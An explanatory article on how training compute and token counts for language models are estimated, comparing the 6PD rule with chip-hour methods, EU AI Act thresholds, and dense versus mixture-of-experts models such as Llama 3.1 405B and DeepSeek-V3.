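# Why Training-Compute and Token Figures for Language Models Are Only Partly Comparable

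## What a training-compute figure and a token count measure

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Two figures commonly describe the scale of training. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used, which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored with a fractional part. The token count is the amount of text used, measured in tokens, which are words and parts of words.

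Two models can have similar token counts but very different training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, and the usual estimation method puts that model's training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The token counts differ by about 5%, but Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much compute, mostly because DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

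### Parameters, tokens and stages of training

A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, passes each token through only some of its blocks, so only some of its parameters are active for each token.

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Each model family has its own tokenizer, so a token is not a fixed quantity of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces. It split 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A different vocabulary would have given a different total for the same pages. Kaplan and colleagues caution that some constants in their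 formulas "depend on the vocabulary size and tokenization" and have no fundamental meaning.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole body of text, and picks up the structure of language and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions, through fine-tuning on example answers and often reinforcement learning. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pretraining.

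### The 6PD rule

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer receives a list of numbers that stands for a token, multiplies those numbers by its weights and adds up the products. Each weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the general formula for matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2 × m × k × n operations, since each of the m × n results requires k multiplications and about k additions. If the first matrix holds a layer's weights and the second holds n tokens, this is two operations per weight per token. Over all the layers, one token's forward pass, the run from input to prediction, therefore takes about 2P operations, where P is the number of parameters.

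Training also needs a backward pass, which works out from the error in the prediction how each weight should change. Every layer performs two calculations here. It computes how the error depends on its weights, which gives the adjustment, and how the error depends on its inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own adjustment. Both are matrix multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so together they cost about 4P. Forward and backward passes then come to 6P operations per token, and for D tokens:

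**Training compute ≈ 6 × P × D**

A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. Training that layer on one token takes 8.4 million operations in the forward pass and 16.8 million in the backward pass, about 25 million in all.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in 2020, and it is still used. *CWM* (2025), on a model for writing code, repeats the derivation almost unchanged, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Outsiders also use the rule to fill in missing figures. *ÜberWeb* (2026) includes a table of training compute for a series of open models, calculated only from their parameter and token counts.

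D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, because processing a passage a second time takes as much arithmetic as the first. P is the number of parameters used to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, this includes only the active parameters.

The rule also omits some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it. The model multiplies the representations of tokens with one another, a step that uses no parameters and requires more computation as the passage gets longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this step adds a fraction equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). For OpenAI's GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, it adds about 1.4%.

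*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the omission was still modest for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference the study puts at about 6%. It adds that training mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more would require the longer formula.

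Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and running the forward pass a second time to recover them, as in the Megatron-LM work. The chips then perform about eight operations per parameter per token, instead of the six used in the rule. Whether to count the extra third as training compute is a matter of definition, since the repeated work saves memory but doesn't change what the model learns.

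### GPT-3 as a worked case

GPT-3 makes a good test of the arithmetic because it is a dense model whose developers printed every input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give it 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule yields

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table by Brown and colleagues lists 3.14 × 10²³, which differs slightly because it starts from the less rounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. They used the same rule and left out attention because it typically takes less than 10% of the total. The match therefore confirms the calculation but does not measure the computation the chips performed.

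The same table covers older models as well, and a few of its rows show how compute and tokens relate:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Operations per parameter per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 300 billion | 6 | 2.25 × 10²⁰ |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 6 | 4.26 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 4.77 × 10²¹ |
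| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3 | 3.30 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 175B | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 3.14 × 10²³ |

OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, yet the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. RoBERTa-Large and GPT-3 2.7B took close to the same amount of compute, but RoBERTa-Large was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens and has less than a seventh of the parameters. For T5-11B, the rule's factor of six drops to three because each token passes through only one of the model's two halves, the encoder or the decoder.

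The 300 billion figure also counts tokens seen. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it thought better, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages that made up most of the collection. At those rates, the 300 billion tokens came from roughly 240 billion tokens of distinct text.

### Units

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures speed. "FLOPS" is ambiguous because it can be the plural of FLOP or short for FLOP per second. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), for example, has a chart of "total FLOPS" that plots amounts of computation.

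Another common unit is the petaFLOP-day (more exactly, the petaFLOP/s-day), the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. OpenAI, which used the unit in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Brown and colleagues list GPT-3 at 3,640 petaFLOP-days, which converts to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Many writers round the unit up to 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, about 16% too high.

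A larger discrepancy comes from the multiply-add. Modern chips can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Counting this as two operations rather than one doubles the training-compute figure. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), a guide from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, counts two because chip makers usually do when they state the speed of their products. Some profilers, which are tools that count a program's operations as it runs, count one. The 6PD rule assumes two. If a multiply-add counted as one, the rule would be 3PD and the figure for GPT-3 would be 1.57 × 10²³.

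Erben and colleagues recommend counting an operation as one operation whether its numbers are stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, even though chips run faster with shorter formats. Epoch AI counts operations the same way in its database of models.

### Counting from the chips

The 6PD rule needs a model's parameters and tokens, which developers may keep secret. A second method starts from the hardware:

**Training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

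The peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for the number format in use. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in recent training runs, has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit formats typically double a chip's peak speed. No training run sustains this speed, because chips have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models.

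Epoch AI works through an example in *Estimation*, the documentation of its database. OpenAI stated that training the largest version of ImageGPT, a model that generates images, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning one V100 chip running for 2,500 days or 2,500 such chips for one day. The V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is

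2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Two of those inputs, the number format and the utilisation, are guesses. OpenAI did not specify the format, and Epoch AI inferred 16 bits from the date and the size of the company. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²².

OpenAI's 2018 analysis applied both methods where it could. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaFLOP-days, while an estimate based on two graphics chips running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% utilisation gave 0.0058. For a much larger automated search for good network designs, the results were 22 and 31 petaFLOP-days. Both pairs agree well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

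Agreement between the two methods means less when the utilisation figure comes from the developer. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by counting the operations the architecture requires, dividing by the time taken, and comparing the result with the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the chip formula returns the original operation count. The methods check each other only if someone measured or assumed the utilisation separately.

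### Who uses the figures

How much error matters depends on how the figure is used. Legislators use training compute as a sign of which models might be powerful enough to need extra oversight. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it afterwards, which is true of few measures of ability. A law with a fixed threshold, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, needs a figure precise enough for two competent people to agree on whether a model exceeds the threshold. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in an annex to its guidelines. The permitted error is 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two would exceed that limit, because it would halve the count.

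Forecasters can use much rougher numbers because they study growth over decades. Training compute has risen from about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron of 1958 to an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, an increase of almost twenty orders of magnitude. A factor-of-two error in one model's figure barely affects that trend. A change of convention partway through the series would be a bigger problem, because it could be mistaken for a change in the rate of growth.

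Scaling researchers, who fit equations linking a model's error to its size, data and compute, are the most exacting, and even they disagree about what to include in P, the parameter count. Every model has a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens in its vocabulary. Looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table from P because they found that doing so gave much cleaner scaling laws. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the table accounts for about 0.4% of the largest GPT-3 but some 31% of GPT-3 Small. Since researchers fit their equations on small models and extend them to large ones, the choice can change the slope of the whole curve. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites work that identifies this choice as one of the main reasons why studies have disagreed with the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues. *Resolving Discrepancies in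 Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) leaves out the embeddings but includes the final layer, which turns the model's output into a score for each possible next token and does require arithmetic.

All of these users depend on what developers publish. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) examined the papers that won awards or honourable mentions in 2021 at three major machine-learning conferences, ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS, and found that none stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. The article is an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* and does not list the papers, so it is better evidence that researchers did not habitually report compute than of how large the reporting gap was. Erben and colleagues still called such reporting unusual in 2025, but they cite the same article for this, and one of them co-wrote it.

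NeurIPS encouraged researchers to report their compute, but it typically required only a description of the hardware and the training setup. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu reject that as a substitute. Such a description can omit the number format, which affects the result of the chip formula. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported using one V100 for a week but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the estimate of the model's training compute by a factor of four.

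## Two ways to count one small model: chip hours and architecture

The chip formula and the 6PD rule can give very different results for the same model. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act, works through eight unnamed models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The highest estimate, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, is for a language model called Model H, which appears to be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The 6PD rule gives that model about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is about a tenth as much and lower than all eight of the annex's estimates.

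### How the Commission asks developers to count

Developers may use either method. The hardware-based method is the chip formula, with a weighted average of peak speeds if they used several types of chip. If the number of chips changed during training, they apply the formula to each period and add the results. For the architecture-based method, they multiply the number of training passes by the operations in one combined forward and backward pass. The Commission accepts 6PD as an approximation of that product for "some dense large language models".

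The true amount must, in the developer's best judgement, be within 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer who reports 10²⁴ FLOP should believe the true amount is between 0.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows this much error partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete, and it expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

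### Model H by both methods

The Commission took the chip time for Model H from the model's card, the page of technical details that a developer publishes with a model. The card listed 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the calculation is

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³.

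The peak speed is well supported. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, derives it from the chip's design: 132 processors, each performing 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The 50% is much less well supported. The Commission assumed it for Model B, an image generator trained on older A100 chips, and reused it for Model H without giving a reason.

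The Commission does not name Model H, so its identity is an inference from the card. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, as the annex does for Model H, and 1.23 billion parameters, which the annex would round to 1 billion. The card also supplies the input that the annex lacks, a training set of up to 9 trillion tokens. By the 6PD rule,

6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

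Since 9 trillion is an upper limit, the true token count could only make this result smaller and the gap wider.

A tenfold gap is unusual. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that regulators treat a large divergence as a possible sign of undercounting or an error in the method.

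### Possible causes of the gap

The 6PD rule leaves out part of the attention computation, which matters more in small models. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes a fuller formula for the operations per token:

6P + 12 × layers × width × passage length.

For a model of this size with 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and passages of 8,192 tokens, the first term is 7.4 billion operations and the second is 3.2 billion. Including the second term would raise the total to about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, still only a seventh of the Commission's figure. Training on longer passages would raise the total further.

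The Commission's test for when attention is negligible would not detect this. According to a footnote, the 6PD rule suits models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Every model in the annex would pass, because each has hundreds of millions of parameters, and one twelfth of even a 131,072-token input is under 11,000. Kaplan and colleagues' formula compares the passage length with the model's width, which is a far stricter test.

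Another possible cause is that Meta used larger models to train this one. It pruned a larger model, meaning that it cut parts out, and then used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the outputs of larger "teachers". The teachers were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A teacher runs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. Running the 8B model over all 9 trillion tokens would take

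2 × 8 billion × 9 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

about twice as much as training the student. The chips could have done both jobs in 370,000 hours at a utilisation of 16%, which is low but believable.

The 70B model would have needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process the same text. At peak speed, the chips could do roughly that much in 370,000 hours, but this would leave no compute to train the student. The 70B model therefore can't have processed all 9 trillion tokens in that time.

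The card also gives a direct reason to doubt that the 370,000 hours include the teachers' work. Meta lists the time spent generating the teachers' outputs in a separate column, as 86,000 hours for the 1B and 3B models together. The two columns add up to about the overall total of 916,000 hours, so they do not seem to overlap. In 86,000 hours, the 8B model could have processed all the text at 47% utilisation, but the 70B model could have processed only about a quarter of it, even at full 16-bit speed.

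That makes low utilisation the more likely explanation. For the chip formula to match the 6PD result, the chips must have averaged only 5% of peak speed. The table applies the same calculation to other models trained on H100s. It uses Meta's published chip hours for the Llama 3.1 models and assumes that all three were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the figure for the largest. It also includes Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which, according to Replicate's *Model Summary*, took seven days to train on 512 chips.

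| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | H100 hours | 6PD result (FLOP) | Utilisation needed for the two methods to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10²² | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 11% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 86,000 | 7.5 × 10²² | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15.6 trillion | 1.46 million | 7.5 × 10²³ | 14% |
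| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15.6 trillion | 7.0 million | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

Among Meta's models, the implied utilisation rises steadily with size. Some rise is expected, since Nvidia's engineers have also measured higher utilisation on larger models. But 5% is very low even for a small one. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s. When they grouped the jobs by number of chips, the lowest group averaged 12%.

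By the 6PD rule, the 3B model needed 2.6 times as much computation as the 1B model, but Meta lists only 24% more chip hours for it. The extra 90,000 hours correspond to a utilisation of about 33% for the extra computation, which is ordinary. If the 1B model's training ran at the same rate, some 310,000 of its 370,000 hours went on something that did not depend on its size. The chips may have been waiting for data or for the teachers' stored outputs, or the hours may include work on the larger model before pruning. They may also include post-training, which the 9 trillion tokens leave out. Two models are too few to settle this, and Meta does not break the hours down.

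Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because chip-based estimates usually depend on an assumed utilisation. For Model H, that assumption could explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

### Two kinds of utilisation

The Commission's formula calls for the average "GPU utilisation" without defining it, and engineers use two measures. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) distinguish them in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the operations that a forward and a backward pass require, regardless of implementation, while hardware FLOPs utilisation counts all the operations that the chips perform.

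The two measures differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, a model with GPT-3's dimensions produces about 275 gigabytes of activations for one passage of 2,048 tokens, while an A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers can spread the model over many chips, but they often also discard most of the activations and recompute them.

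Full recomputation increases the number of operations by a third. In one test on a single layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, Korthikanti and colleagues found that it lengthened the combined forward and backward pass by 39%. They proposed recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but need little computation. For GPT-3 this adds 2.7% to the operations, and the two measures of utilisation are close, at 51.4% and 52.8%.

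They also trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s. Model FLOPs utilisation was 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with their own method. But with full recomputation, the chips performed about four operations for every three counted in that figure, so hardware FLOPs utilisation was about 56%. The chips were about equally busy with both methods, although training ran 29% faster with the new one.

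The Commission excludes recomputation from training compute, so the chip formula requires model FLOPs utilisation. A developer who instead used hardware FLOPs utilisation, which counts recomputation, would overstate the total by a third if the training run used full recomputation. The result would still pass the accuracy test, but with little room for other errors. The Commission sets the margin as a share of the reported figure, and the overstatement would be 25% of that figure.

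Recomputation cannot explain Model H either. If Meta recomputed every activation for Llama 3.2 1B, the 6PD result would still imply a hardware FLOPs utilisation below 7%.

Developers usually work out model FLOPs utilisation from a formula for the architecture, and the formula can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues checked such figures against counters inside the chips, which record how much of the time the matrix-multiplication units are active. For one mixture-of-experts model, the training software reported 54% utilisation and the counters showed 26%. The software counted operations as if the model's blocks worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed these to 512, so the count was about three times the true number. A chip-based estimate using the reported 54% would have included the same error.

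The counters include recomputation, so they measure something closer to hardware FLOPs utilisation. For an 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and video, the counters showed 34% when the software reported 26%. The software's figure rose to 33% once the engineers included the repeated forward pass.

A compute estimate based on chip hours also depends on the period over which the developer averages utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model FLOPs utilisation of 21% for steady pretraining, 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts, and 13.7% for a later phase with longer passages. Applying the 21% figure to all the pretraining hours would overstate the compute by about a sixth.

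### The 30% margin

A 30% margin around the chip-based estimate for Model H runs from about 4.6 to 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The same margin around the 6PD result runs from 4.6 to 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. The upper end of the second range is less than a fifth of the lower end of the first, so the two estimates cannot both meet the standard.

An assumed utilisation of 50% stays within the margin only if the true value is between 35% and 65%. Of the six models in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B comes close. No other fixed assumption would work for every model, because Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%. The top of that range is three times the bottom, while the top of a 30% margin is less than twice the bottom. A guess of 40% would just cover Epoch AI's narrower range for large training runs, 30% to 50%. A developer with good logs can meet the standard by measuring its own utilisation, but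 someone working from a model card, as the Commission was here, often can't.

### Which models pass 10²³ FLOP

The choice of method can affect a model's legal status. Under the guidelines, a model that can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP should normally count as a general-purpose AI model, which brings duties such as documentation. This criterion is indicative, and the Commission can depart from it if the model's abilities suggest a different classification. Model H is well above the threshold by chip hours but below it by the 6PD rule. With attention included, the estimate is so close to the threshold that its 30% margin includes values on both sides.

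Model A also falls above or below the threshold depending on the counting method. The Commission used the 6PD rule for this language model, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and got 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Those details match Phi-3-mini. If Model A is Phi-3-mini, its chip hours at the 50% utilisation assumed for Model H would give 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice as much and above the threshold.

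Even with a single method, training compute does not follow model size. Model C has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as Model A. But its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, almost eleven times as many, so the 6PD rule gives it a larger total:

6 × 600 million × 36 trillion = 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as its threshold because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. But in the Commission's own estimates, Model C exceeds the threshold with fewer than a billion parameters, and Model A falls short with nearly four billion. The Commission sees an advantage in combining model size and data in one number, because a single threshold can then cover both. However, the number alone does not show whether a developer trained a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more.

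## Sparse and dense models: DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a similar 14.8 trillion. The models differ much more in parameters, but which model is larger depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total, about two-thirds more than Llama, but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, less than a tenth of Llama's 405 billion. The 6PD rule, correctly applied with the 37 billion figure, puts DeepSeek-V3 at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. Using the 671 billion figure would wrongly put it far above that threshold.

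### How a token reaches its experts

In both models, each layer consists mainly of attention followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and uses all of every layer for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and the first three work in the same way. Each of the other 58 has 257 small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and each token uses only eight of them.

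A small component called the router picks the eight experts. It holds a list of numbers for each routed expert and multiplies it by the token's own list of 7,168 numbers to get a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting each by that expert's score divided by the sum of the eight scores. Each of the 58 layers has its own router, so a token can go to different experts in each one.

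Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore added a small adjustment to each expert's score, which affected the choice of experts but not the weight given to each one's output. After every training step, the program lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underloaded ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this balanced the load well enough that no token had to skip an expert. Every token therefore used the same number of parameters. Other training programs cap the number of tokens that an expert can take and drop the excess, so the average token uses fewer parameters than the published active count, and 6PD gives too high a figure.

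Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B to make training as stable as possible, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains.

### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions are enough to reconstruct its total and active parameter counts. Each expert has three 7,168 by 2,048 weight matrices, or about 44 million parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the 257 experts of one layer at 11.3 billion parameters. Over 58 layers, that makes 656 billion, or 98% of the model. Each token passes through only nine experts per layer, which hold 23 billion parameters across all 58 layers. Attention adds 11.4 billion, and the remaining parts bring the active count to about 37 billion.

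The correct calculation for DeepSeek-V3 is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and the incorrect one is

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The error is a factor of 18, large enough to reverse the comparison with Llama. DeepSeek-V3 would seem to have taken about 60% more compute, when it actually took less than a tenth as much.

Someone who took the 6PD formula out of context from the European Commission's guidelines could make this mistake, because the guidelines define P as "the total number of model parameters". But they offer the formula only for some dense models and give no version for mixtures of experts. The developer of a sparse model has to use the more general method and count the operations in one full pass, which depend on the active parameters. Epoch AI tells its estimators to count only the active experts, and *ÜberWeb* does the same for Trinity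 Large, a newer open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens seen | 6PD with active parameters (FLOP) | 6PD with total parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
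| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

Trinity Large has about as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and its developers trained it on more tokens, yet its training took about a twenty-ninth of the compute. It has 31 times as many total parameters as active ones, compared with 18 times for DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a general move towards hundreds of small experts. As models become sparser, total parameter count becomes a poorer guide to training compute.

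DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count also depends on which parts are included. The Nvidia engineers give 685 billion because they include a 14-billion-parameter module that DeepSeek used in training to predict one extra token ahead. Users can run the model without this module.

The choice between total and active parameters also affects the ratio of tokens to parameters, which researchers use to judge how long a developer trained a model relative to its size. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, close to what Meta's scaling experiments had suggested for its compute budget. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Relative to model size, DeepSeek therefore trained about ten times as long as Meta if only active parameters are counted, but little more than half as long if all parameters are.

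Counting only active parameters gives the right amount of arithmetic for a sparse model, but the same amount of arithmetic can produce a better model in a sparse design than in a dense one. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 was the strongest open model at the time, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, since DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and used different data. Still, a model trained with a third of the compute set by the EU threshold outperformed one trained with almost four times that compute. Counting operations correctly doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because operations in sparse and dense models count equally toward the threshold.

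### DeepSeek's own count

DeepSeek has also published a fuller count of training compute than 6PD. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, whereas six times the active parameters gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the fuller count comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% more than 6PD.

The difference comes from attention. Based on the model's published dimensions, multiplying tokens with one another takes about 31 billion operations per token. Adding this to the parameter term, without the embedding table, gives almost exactly 250 billion. The other entries in the comparison are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues list 2,448 billion operations for Llama 3.1 405B, slightly more than six times its parameter count. For a dense 72-billion-parameter model they list 394 billion, which is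 9% less than six times its parameter count, and they do not explain the shortfall.

DeepSeek reports two utilisation figures for the same DeepSeek-V3 training speed, 38.9% and 43.7% of the chips' 16-bit peak. They differ only in which comparisons between tokens they count. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones, so it never needs to compare a token with those that follow it. These unnecessary comparisons make up almost half of all possible pairs of tokens in a passage. The lower figure counts only the comparisons the model needs, which is called causal attention. The higher figure counts every pair, as some training software does.

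Dividing the two reported speeds by the number of tokens each chip processed per second gives about 250 billion operations per token by the causal count and 280 billion by the full count. The totals for the run are therefore 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission asks for the operations "performed in a full pass", which suggests the causal count if the software skips the unused half, but the Commission doesn't address the point directly.

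Neither count seems to include the module that predicts an extra token. The module consists of one more layer, a matrix that combines its inputs, and a second use of the model's output layer. By the published dimensions, each token uses about 1.6 billion parameters in the module, which adds about 10 billion operations per token, or 4%. DeepSeek added the module to improve the main model, so these operations contributed to training. Including them raises the causal count to about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 17% above the 6PD result and still within the Commission's 30% margin.

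### Checking the count against the chips

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips, the hours behind most of its widely quoted training cost. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It has slower links between chips and is weaker at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use, but its 16-bit peak is the same 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips could have performed

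2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 6PD result of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 35% of that. DeepSeek's own count is 39%, which matches the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues calculated from the training speed. Chip hours alone rule out the count of 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is based on total parameters, because the chips would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, or three times their 8-bit peak.

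The agreement is weaker evidence for the exact total than it looks. DeepSeek also states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, which comes to exactly 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. The published hours therefore look like a measured speed multiplied by the token count rather than a record of the time used by the whole run. If so, they can't be used to detect an error in the token count, and they leave out time lost to interruptions.

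Llama 3.1 405B offers a second check. Its training took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11.6 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining hours on the H800, and its 6PD result is 11.5 times as large. The two chips have the same peak 16-bit throughput, so the hours support the 6PD ratio between the models if utilisation was similar.

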